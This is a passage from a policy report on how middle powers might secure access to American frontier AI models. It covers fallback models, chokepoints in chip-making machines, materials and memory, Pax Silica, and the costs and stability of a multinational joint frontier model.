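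But changing suppliers has drawbacks. Nvidia's system for dividing text into tokens breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as SEA-LION's earlier one did, which makes the model slower to use and harder to train in those languages. The Singaporean team kept it because replacing it would have meant altering the model itself. Safety work may not carry over either. According to the page for the Qwen-based version from May, nobody has aligned it for safety and users should do this themselves. A government that deployed such a model in a hurry would have to add its own safeguards with little time to do so.

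The dependence on chips is deeper, since every programme described here used American ones. South Korea has its own chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, but Kan and colleagues judge them clearly behind Nvidia and AMD in scale, software and availability. Kan and colleagues also write that money can buy the land, power and buildings but cannot guarantee access to the latest chips.

An American ban on chip sales would take effect more slowly than a ban on model access, because the chips already in the country would keep running. A middle power could not add chips or replace failed ones, and its reserve would fall behind at the rate in the table above. Latency therefore gives a country perhaps a year or two to negotiate or find another source when its supplier controls both models and chips. Nvidia wants to keep selling to customers other than a handful of American companies, but the US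 government decides what it may export.

### Combining several suppliers' models

Organisations can build a system that sends each request to whichever model suits it, so many may never need to replace one model with another in a single step. A cheap local model might handle routine letters, SEA-LION might handle questions in Burmese, and an expensive American model might handle the hardest analysis. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* quotes Mark Pereira of the SEA-LION team as saying that SEA-LION will not be a single solution for everything and may become part of a larger system of this kind.

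Software that can switch between models makes a reserve more useful. If the American model becomes unavailable, the software sends requests to the next best one and routine work continues. Staff also practise switching every day, without needing a drill. Leicht recommends the same arrangement as a defence against price rises, because a customer who can leave has some bargaining power.

Using a variety of models does not help with tasks that only a frontier model can do. If an agency uses a frontier model for one request in ten, because no other model can find a subtle flaw in its software, then weaker models cannot handle that request when the agency loses access. Variety also protects only against failures that the suppliers do not share. A hospital that divides its work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can shift work to the other two if one goes bankrupt or doubles its prices, but the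 US government could restrict access to all three.

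## Chip-making machines, materials and memory as chokepoints

The substitute models that middle powers can build all run on American-designed chips. But the companies that design those chips rely on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory to get them made. Some governments therefore hope to secure access to AI by controlling a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and others cannot quickly replace.

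### What makes a chokepoint usable

Wilse-Samson, in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, lists concentration, difficulty of substitution, criticality and the time needed to build alternatives as the features that give a supplier power. These all describe how much the customer would suffer. A government that wants to use a chokepoint must also be able to bear the consequences, and it needs the legal freedom to act. Four tests cover both sides:

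- Concentration: how much of the supply the holder controls.
- Time to replace: how long customers would need to find another source, and how soon a shortage would start to hurt them.
- The holder's own losses: the sales it would give up and the retaliation it would face.
- Legal control: which governments can permit or forbid a sale.

The table covers concentration and time. The times are rough judgements, because nobody has yet had to replace most of these suppliers.

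| Product | Who supplies it | When a stoppage would hurt | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands, 100% | Gradually, since existing machines keep running | Probably a decade or more |
| Silicon wafers | Two Japanese companies, about 51% | Within months, as stocks run out | A few years, by expanding rivals' plants |
| Advanced photoresists (light-sensitive chemicals) | Mostly Japanese companies | Within months, since they do not keep long | One to several years |
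| High-bandwidth memory | Two South Korean companies, about 80% in mid-2025 | Within weeks or months | Several years |

Withholding a product can take a long time to do harm, even if the product is very hard to replace. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. If chipmakers already had 350 and deliveries stopped for a year, they would have one-sixth fewer machines than the 420 they had planned for. ASML could hurt them sooner by withdrawing the engineers who maintain the installed machines. Every AI processor needs memory, so a halt in supply would stop production once stocks ran out. But withholding any of these products would take effect more slowly than the American order did in June.

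### Dutch lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines can make chips down to the generation known as 7 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength, and chipmakers need them for the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and its only competitor in DUV immersion is Nikon of Japan. EUV took about two decades and tens of billions of dollars to develop.

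If any chokepoint gives a middle power influence over Washington, the Dutch one in chip-making machines should. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tests that idea in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, using interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials to study the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which the United States asked the Netherlands to restrict sales to China. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, sounded confident in November 2022, when she said that the United States could not simply impose its wishes "because the Americans need us too".

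The Netherlands had already yielded to American pressure over EUV machines, which it has never let ASML ship to China, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of 11 types of American chip-making equipment and asked its allies to do the same. In January 2023 President Biden brought up DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month.

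The Dutch government announced a licence requirement for the best DUV machines in March 2023. According to its *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher cited national security as the reason for the rule, which took effect on 1 September. But the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. American officials objected when they found out, and ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) confirms that the Dutch government then withdrew part of a licence.

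By then Washington had also begun to regulate ASML directly. American export law usually exempts foreign products with only a little American content. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed this exemption for certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production in China. This brought two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, under American licensing even though ASML builds them in the Netherlands.

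The Netherlands responded in September 2024 with its own licence requirement for the same two models. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) says the company would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington, and calls this a technical change. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited security as the reason, and the government promised to judge each application separately. The Netherlands regained formal control over the licences only by adopting a rule that matched the American one.

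### How far American parts and law reach

ASML's EUV monopoly rests partly on American permission. In the late 1990s ASML joined an American research consortium and received a licence to make EUV machines, while tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. It then bought the leading American lithography company. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego still makes the EUV light source, and another in California makes inspection tools.

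American export law cannot force ASML to sell to an American customer. But if the Dutch government held back EUV machines, Washington could hold back the light sources, and ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone. Washington also has the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes two new versions of this rule, from December 2024, that cover some foreign-made chip equipment going to China.

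One American official told Dylan that this rule had been a "pistol on the table" throughout the talks. Several officials regretted not pushing harder or sooner. They had held back mainly to preserve alliances, and partly because they feared allies would design American parts out of their products. None named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

Former officials may prefer to remember themselves as unafraid. The Dutch also never made a threat, so the interviews cannot show how Washington would have reacted to one. It is still telling that people whose job was to anticipate the Dutch response did not think of a threat. The Netherlands may have received a concession in the October 2022 controls, which hurt American equipment makers first. A senior American official publicly called them a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would share the cost. Dylan doubts they were much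 of a concession, because Washington wanted them anyway.

The proposed US MATCH Act would place a tougher demand on the Dutch. Its sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment from the United States or its partners (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). Allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on sales and servicing in China (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

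Dutch ministers lobbied in Washington in June. In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said that the cabinet would follow parliament in writing to Congress (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*). The bill's supporters hope to pass it this month as part of the annual defence bill. The Dutch have not publicly threatened to delay machines for American customers.

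The AI boom has increased ASML's importance to the United States while reducing the company's reliance on China. ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China, down from nearly a third last year. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (cited in 葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). That loss would be painful but bearable. By contrast, stopping all exports for three months would delay about €11.7 billion in sales at the current rate, before any American retaliation.

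### Japanese materials and equipment

Japan's position depends on many companies, none of them as dominant as ASML. Shin-Etsu and Sumco hold about 29% and 22% of the world market for silicon wafers. Japanese companies account for about 29% of global sales of chip-making equipment, second only to American companies. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply and develop photoresist for EUV lithography. A customer might replace one Japanese supplier fairly quickly but could hardly replace all of them at once.

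The Japanese government can also apply pressure in small steps. Exporters can ship controlled goods to 42 favoured countries, including the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, under a simplified licence. Most other destinations require individual or stricter licences. The government can therefore slow supplies to a favoured country by removing it from this group, without announcing a ban.

Japan, like the Netherlands, has followed American policy on China. In July 2023 it began requiring export licences for 23 types of advanced equipment. This was a considerable risk, since China buys around 30% of Japan's chip equipment exports and dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two metals that Japan's chip industry needs. The MATCH Act would put Japan under the same pressure as the Netherlands. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets.

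### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

Japan has once used its chip materials against another advanced economy. In October 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans who had done forced labour for it before and during the Second World War. Japan said a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. In July 2019, it stopped allowing simplified licences for exports of three materials to South Korea: advanced photoresists, the hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers use for etching and cleaning, and fluorinated polyimide for flexible screens. Each export licence application could then take about 90 days. In August, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of favoured countries.

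Japan said it was correcting weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. South Korea saw the measures as punishment for the court ruling, removed Japan from its own favoured list and complained to the World Trade Organization.

Japan exported no hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in August 2019, and shipments stayed well below their earlier level for years. But Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big memory makers, never had to halt production. They used up stocks and looked for other suppliers, and Japan began to approve some photoresist shipments within about a month. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, mainly because memory prices had been falling since before the dispute.

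South Korea found substitutes with public money and foreign help. The South Korean company Soulbrain expanded its output of very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials began producing the gas form in 2020. The American company DuPont agreed to make EUV photoresist in South Korea. Samsung also bought photoresist from a partly Japanese-owned producer in Belgium.

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes the result as South Korea building up domestic industries to decouple from Japan. This is truer of hydrogen fluoride than of photoresist. Korean trade figures show that Japan's share of hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to 8% in 2022, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from about 93% to 77%. South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, the simpler chemical, within a year or two but still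 depended on Japan for the more difficult photoresist.

The dispute ended in March 2023, when President Yoon proposed that a South Korean foundation compensate the victims instead of Japanese companies. Japan lifted the restrictions on the three materials that month, and South Korea dropped its complaint. By July each country had put the other back on its favoured list.

Japan thus got much of what it wanted on compensation, but nearly four years late and from a new president with his own reasons for improving relations, including the threat from North Korea. By then the restrictions were doing little damage. Japanese chemical companies had lost business in South Korea, and South Korean shoppers had boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and cars. The episode suggests that a chokepoint can cause alarm within days but may not produce a concession before the other side adapts. Japan had also targeted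 a country roughly as powerful as itself, whereas the United States could retaliate much harder.

### South Korean memory

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside an AI processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. In mid-2025 SK Hynix and Samsung together supplied about four-fifths of this memory, and Micron, an American company, supplied nearly all the rest.

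Of the three countries' chokepoints, South Korea's hold on memory chips would probably hurt American AI companies fastest. Micron could not fill the gap soon, because a new memory factory takes years to build and customers already buy almost everything it makes. But a South Korean embargo would also give Micron a strong reason to expand, probably with American subsidies, whereas ASML has no rival in EUV that could expand in the same way.

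South Korea would be risking its main industry, chips, which made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. It has more to withhold than it did under Park Chung-hee, but also more to lose, and it still needs American protection and American consent for its nuclear plans.

Seoul can restrict memory exports under its own law, but here too American export rules apply. Since December 2024 those rules have covered high-bandwidth memory sold to China, including memory that foreign companies make with American technology. South Korean factories also depend on American tools. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring such tools into their Chinese plants, and later replaced it with one-year approvals. Washington can therefore put pressure on both companies every year without issuing a new rule.

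### The case for building on bottlenecks

Leicht advises middle powers to look for a bottleneck, a sector that stands between progress in AI and its effects in the real world, instead of building national models. As intelligence becomes cheap, the other things production needs become relatively scarce. An AI system may design a vaccine or a weapon, but somebody still has to make it. Leicht's examples include lithography, robotics in Japan and South Korea, industrial capacity in Germany, and unusual sources of data in Israel and Singapore.

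A bottleneck gives AI companies a profitable reason to serve the country that controls it, even if complying with local rules is expensive. It also gives a great power a strategic reason to share its AI. Leicht compares AI to a multiplier, in that if it makes every factory far more productive, an ally with more factories adds a great deal to American strength. The ally could trade that contribution for access to models, compute and protection.

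Leicht recommends concentrating economic policy on such sectors, buying only enough compute to run important models at home, and negotiating early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more valuable. If AI disappoints, the country will still have stronger industries. Chatham House gives similar advice and adds that governments should be able to block foreign takeovers of valuable companies. It regards Britain's loss of DeepMind to Google in 2014 as a strategic mistake.

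This strategy relies more on being useful than on being dangerous. It requires a bargain in which both sides gain, and the country holding the chokepoint need not stop any shipments. South Korea's 2025 deal with Washington fits this strategy, since it probably came about mostly because of South Korea's money and industrial capacity. But a useful partner still needs a way to respond if the other side takes its contribution and then withholds the model.

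### Why compelling access may cost too much

Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a later essay on Dylan's site, argues that middle powers cannot use chokepoints to compel access to American models, because they would have to withstand American retaliation. According to the study of ASML, cutting off supply could succeed only if the great power could not easily find a substitute and would lose more from the stoppage than the middle power. The middle power would also have to survive escalation, at least for a while, including in other areas such as finance or defence.

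The Netherlands meets the condition on substitutes and probably fails the other two. It could do enormous damage to American AI companies, but ASML would suffer immediately, and the Netherlands also depends on the United States for cloud computing, payments and military protection. A Dutch stoppage would also be hard to aim. Most American AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to cut off a Taiwanese company to hurt American ones.

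guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, points out further difficulties. A stoppage encourages customers to look for alternatives, so a government may be able to use its chokepoint only once. Cutting off a leading customer would also deprive ASML of the close cooperation that helps keep it ahead. The government would have to bring a reluctant private company along, and the founders of the next ASML might prefer to set up elsewhere. The Dutch experience of 2023, when ASML rushed machines to China while its government was trying to satisfy Washington, shows that a company and its government can want different things.

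These arguments are convincing against an open ultimatum. A government that threatened to stop EUV deliveries unless it received the next Claude model would risk its largest technology company for something it could partly replace with open-weight models. The threat might make more sense if the country were under serious cyberattack and only a frontier model could help, but it would then also badly need American goodwill.

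### Deterrence without a threat, and acting together

A chokepoint might protect its holder without any threat. American officials considering whether to cut off a country may decide against it because their own companies depend on that country. This is deterrence, not compellence, so the holder need not demand anything or prove its resolve. Winter-Levy and colleagues' advice for Chokepoint World relies on this reluctance.

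The June suspension is discouraging on this point because the order made no exception for Dutch, Japanese or South Korean users. Other agencies did not review it, so officials who might have worried about chip supplies may never have seen it. Quiet dependence on a country's supplies protects that country only if the people making the decision know about the dependence and have time to consider it. This protection may be stronger against a slow, deliberate policy of giving particular allies worse access than against a sudden order that covers all foreigners.

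Some evidence supports it. Biden's officials held off for a time from using their strongest rule against ASML, partly so that allies would keep buying American parts. But they were protecting American influence over the Netherlands and were not worried about what the Dutch might do.

Another reply is that states could act together. An EUV machine needs mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German, and a chip factory that uses one also needs Japanese chemicals and equipment. War on the Rocks describes these companies as links that are individually insufficient but collectively necessary. Its argument is about deterring an invasion of Taiwan, but the same dependence could make the United States more cautious. Chatham House argues that pooling makes it harder to isolate or coerce any one member.

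To illustrate when this would help, suppose that guaranteed access to frontier models is worth 30 units to each country, that a stoppage would cost each country 10 units in lost sales, and that the United States can inflict 60 units of harm in total before retaliation hurts its own interests too much. A country acting alone would lose 70 units to gain 30, so nobody would believe its threat. If four countries acted together and the retaliation were split equally among them, each would lose 25 units to gain 30, which would make the threat just barely believable.

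The result assumes that the total amount of American retaliation is fixed. Washington could instead concentrate it on the weakest member or offer one member a separate deal. Members would also be tempted to profit from each other's restraint. For example, Nikon would gain if ASML stopped selling DUV machines. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American troops, would find it harder to hold out than Germany or the Netherlands. In 2023 it was Washington that brought the Dutch and Japanese governments together, for its own purposes.

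A country without a chokepoint may still benefit from joint action. Small Wars Journal (2026) says that Finland has no chokepoint and exerts economic influence indirectly, through the EU's common market. The dispute over the MATCH Act is a small test of whether Europe can act together. Jetten says that several European countries have offered solidarity, and the European Commission has objected to controls that one ally imposes on another. So far this support has consisted of letters and statements. The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip supply chains, in the same month its ministers lobbied against the bill in Washington.

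### No known case of success

No government is publicly known to have used a chokepoint to obtain access to a frontier model. The United Arab Emirates may come closest. Chatham House describes how it used its capital, energy and location to negotiate access to advanced American models and a place in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. But other countries also have money and electricity, and the United Arab Emirates did not threaten to withhold what it offered.

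In Japan's case, the United States may have been the one applying pressure. Features and Targets cites reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. The paper treats this as a sign that Washington already uses access as a tool of foreign policy. Japan's strength in chip materials may have made it a partner worth rewarding, but there is no evidence that Japan demanded this access or linked it to exports.

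No state is known to have used a chokepoint to win a safety commitment, such as a promise to test a model before release or to delay a dangerous one. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments have bargained with Washington over export controls, tariffs, investment and defence, but none has publicly made the supply of machines, materials or memory depend on how American companies develop AI.

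## Alliances for access and a shared frontier model

Middle powers that cannot force the United States to share its best AI models may be able to get access to them by agreement. Many have started by joining an American-led alliance, which requires little of them. Some analysts also want middle powers to pool their assets with one another, and a few have worked out what these countries would need to build a frontier model together.

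### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. One of its aims is to reduce dependence on China. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* lists Sweden, Finland, India and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that joined over the following months. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Canada was not among them, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* mentions its absence as a common criticism of the group.

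The EU joined Pax Silica late because France at first opposed it, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The European Commission signed on 25 June 2026. By then, Europeans had been without Fable 5 for almost two weeks on Washington's orders. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty and does not mention the suspension. Brookings instead argues that middle powers fall back on American frameworks because they have not built their own.

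In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025), the signatories promise to work together on screening foreign investment, protecting sensitive technology and countering unfair trade practices such as dumping. In the one sentence on access, they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration lists frontier models among the areas for partnership. It sets no date or minimum level of access and provides no remedy for a partner that is refused.

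Two later documents add little. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, supporting "pro-innovation regulation" and saying they intend to expand access to compute. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea but no EU country, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists its five planned working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, investment hubs and security. None is specifically about access to models, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no treaty obligations.

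Pax Silica therefore does not guarantee access. Six months after the founding signatories promised to try to provide it, the American order cut off Britain, Japan and the other four partners along with everyone else. Membership may still bring investment and give a country some priority for favours, such as the early access to Mythos that Washington reportedly promised some Japanese banks.

It may also come with a condition. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments. According to a passage quoted by Brookings, signatories of the Pax Silica declaration cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while signing up to Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, so Washington could apply the same wording to a European or Japanese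 project. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

### The case for pooling capacity

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a Chatham House paper (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), sets out four pathways. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Governments can combine these pathways. South Korea, for example, specialises in memory chips, has joined Pax Silica and is paying for its own models. Combining them becomes difficult if the superpower demands exclusivity, because alignment could then rule out some ways of sharing sovereignty.

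Brookings makes the fullest case for sharing. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea jointly pay for work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country keeps control of its own applications. The countries would stay in Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's. Their shared effort would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where American companies are less entrenched and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. The coalition would avoid competing on cost because China is already strong in this field and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

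Its most useful idea is to use public purchasing to guarantee demand. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. The EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion in public money for large computing centres called AI gigafactories. Committing just 0.5% of one year's public purchasing to the coalition's products would match that sum without new borrowing. Companies could then raise money against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but they contain security exceptions that Brookings wants governments to use.

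Brookings estimates that the proposal would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that existing European and national funding instruments could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Members would still depend on American chips, and on American models for work that needs frontier capabilities. They would gain an industry that Washington might not want to lose, and some protection for their most important services.

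### What governments have agreed

In a January speech quoted by Hague (2026), the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for "building coalitions that work" issue by issue. Much of what followed is still only intentions.

| Initiative | Status | What it commits governments to |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | Signed, by the EU in June 2026 | Cooperation, with no binding duties |
| San Francisco Declaration | Signed by ten countries in November 2026 | Working groups and shared definitions |
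| EU gigafactories | Bidding opened in July 2026 | Up to €10 billion of public money |
| Canada's entry into SAFE, an EU defence-buying programme | Agreed | Lets Canadian firms bid for defence contracts |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed in June 2026 | Would add criteria other than price to public purchasing |
| British work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security | Announced as a plan in April 2026 | Nothing specific yet |
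| British-Canadian partnership on deploying AI | Proposed by a think tank | Nothing |

Of these, only the gigafactories and SAFE involve money or legal rights, and SAFE is about weapons. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* cites SAFE as a foundation that Britain and Canada could use for their own AI partnership.

Britain has the hardest choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said something similar in April but added that this should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States. A British government can hold both positions as long as cooperation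 is limited to meetings. It would have to choose if a coalition asked for a large share of its AI budget, or for a promise to support the other members against American pressure.

### What a joint frontier model would cost

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, proposed a multinational partnership to build frontier AI. Just after the June suspension, Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) estimated that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht thinks it is worth doing only if the best models are decisively better than the rest and Washington cannot be trusted to share them. In that case, a cheaper model that trails the frontier would not solve the problem. If access stays open, Leicht considers importing the better option.

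| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing companies, such as parts of Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Computing power to use before the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy, grid improvements and power stations | 13 |
| American AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
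| Total | 486–511 |

The $80 billion would pay for things like cheaper electricity for industry and grants to regions that host data centres. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes". The staff would include about seven founders on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others. The estimate allows $10 billion for the senior researchers, but at the salaries given they would cost less than $5 billion. Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

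A company run by its founders would do the work, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. Governments would own the company, so they could recover some of the money if it succeeded. The cost would average $125 billion a year, well under 1% of the EU's annual output. Governments could afford this, but they would have to borrow much of it for a venture with no clear business case.

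Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would already put it near $600 billion. The EU took almost 18 months to go from announcing its gigafactories to inviting bids, and a delay of that length would add about $300 billion.

The chip budget may be too small even without a delay. Today's largest training run probably used about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If each Blackwell chip does the work of two H100s, 3 million Blackwells could complete a run of that size in 24 days, on the assumptions used earlier for the 100,000-chip reserve. But Leicht hopes the project could have a frontier model about two years after its launch. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 25 times bigger by then, and a single run would occupy every chip for about 20 months. Spending the whole chip budget on the better chips available then would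 cut this to about nine months, but leave nothing for experiments. The project could catch up on this budget only if growth in training runs slowed or its researchers found more efficient methods.

### Members and chips

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe has the money and industry, Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand might cooperate. Other countries could buy guaranteed but slightly lower-grade access, without a vote.

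Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but Leicht doubts that they would reliably join. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops, and Seoul is still waiting for American help with its submarines and nuclear fuel. Britain is the ally most likely to meet Washington's security requirements, so it could hope for new data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* already advises the British government to make its access serve the interests of both Washington and the leading developers. All three countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, months after the suspension had shown them how little protection Pax Silica gave. Preferences can change, though, and Leicht points to Canada as an ally whose relations with Washington soured quickly.

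The coalition could not easily make up for the loss of these countries by spending more. Britain has many of the researchers, and Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory chips that the coalition would need for bargaining.

The coalition would need to bargain because its chips would come from Nvidia, an American company. A government that had just withheld a model from foreigners would have good reason to withhold the chips needed to build an equivalent. Leicht sees two defences. The first is that Nvidia wants many customers and has influence in Washington. The second is that the coalition could threaten to withhold lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory if the United States stopped the chip sales, an arrangement Leicht calls a "coercion shield".

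This threat is more promising than using a chokepoint to demand access to Claude, because Washington would only have to let an existing trade continue. But without Japan and South Korea, the shield would consist mostly of lithography machines. Withholding them would take a long time to hurt the United States, whereas the project would suffer immediately if chip deliveries stopped. The shield also relies on Americans expecting the project to fail, as Leicht acknowledges. The better the project's first models were, the more reason American intelligence agencies would have to stop the next chip shipment.

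The project would also need American coding agents until it had its own, and their developers might refuse to equip a competitor.

### How private deals could break up a coalition

Suppose five countries equally split the cost of a joint model, which is 100 units. If the model succeeds, each country gets 50 units of benefit from access that nobody can withdraw. The last column shows what Washington would have to offer one member to leave, if that member then got nothing from the project.

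| Members | Each pays | Each gains | Offer needed to tempt one away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 30 | More than 30 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | More than 25 |
| 3 | 33 | 17 | More than 17 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | Anything |

Each departure raises costs for the remaining members and lowers the offer needed to persuade the next one to leave. Washington doesn't need to buy off every member, because the project stops being worthwhile once three have left. It can offer even less if members doubt the model will succeed. If they think the chance of success is only even, each of the five expects to gain 5 units, so an offer of 6 is enough to start the collapse.

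But a member should be wary of such an offer, because Washington makes it in response to the coalition and has less reason to honour it once the coalition is gone. If a government thinks there is only a 60% chance that Washington will keep a promise worth 40 units, the offer is worth 24, so the government should stay in a project it is confident will succeed. Some governments might also join in the hope of receiving such an offer, which would make the coalition look stronger than it is.

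Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and facilities at the start, in a form they cannot take back. If each of the five countries in the example had already paid in 12 of its 20 units, leaving would save it only 8, and Washington would have to offer it more than 42 instead of 30. Brookings would make access to shared computing power depend on continued contributions. Both rules help keep members in, but they also make joining a bigger decision, so a government that expects a good offer from Washington will hesitate to join.

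In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a cheaper trial, in which middle powers first form a coalition to pool their chokepoints and negotiate for access to American models. They would learn whether the coalition holds together before spending $500 billion on any model they might later build through the same structure. guywj concedes that private deals could break up this coalition too. The sequence is sensible for governments that are unsure of one another, but the negotiations would take time while the price of the model rose, and they would use the same chokepoints that Leicht wants to save for protecting the chip supply.

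### An American guarantee of access

The AI counterpart of extended deterrence would be an American promise to keep supplying an ally with frontier AI, especially in a crisis, when the ally's cyber defenders would need it most. In one respect, this promise should be easier to believe than a nuclear guarantee, because the United States might lose a city by defending an ally with nuclear weapons but would give up very little by letting the ally keep using a model.

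But Washington would also lose little by breaking the promise. A president who abandoned an ally under attack would do lasting damage to every other American alliance. The three-week suspension of a model did some harm to American hopes of selling AI abroad, as Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, yet the EU signed Pax Silica while the suspension was still in force. Washington could also break the promise quietly by supplying late or weaker versions, particularly if only the American government were using the best models.

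A written agreement would help less than it might seem. A later president could withdraw from it or interpret it narrowly, and Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was its reason for the June order. The models also belong to private companies, so the government would be promising access to something it does not own.

American troops in South Korea make the nuclear guarantee more believable because an attack on the country would involve them immediately. Data centres might similarly make a promise of access to AI more believable. Leicht suggests that middle powers host computing capacity for American developers in exchange for equal treatment, so that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale in the host country. The contracts would be with the companies, which would then have a reason to lobby for an exemption to protect their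 investments. But the companies would still have to obey an order, as Anthropic did in June.

A stronger guarantee would place a copy of the model in the ally's territory, under the ally's control. This would resemble the loan of American nuclear weapons to West Germany, and Washington could not end it just by sending a letter. But the United States would worry about theft, since a thief who copied the model could use it indefinitely. The copy would also go out of date within months unless Washington kept replacing it, and Washington could decide each time not to.

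A promise to consult allies before restricting a model would be much easier to get, as South Korea's success in winning consultation in the Washington Declaration suggests. In June, two weeks' notice might have spared users most of the disruption, because Anthropic built its new classifier in about that time. Washington would probably still demand the right to skip the notice in an emergency, and it treated the flaw in Fable 5 as an emergency.

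## Using leverage to shape AI safety rules

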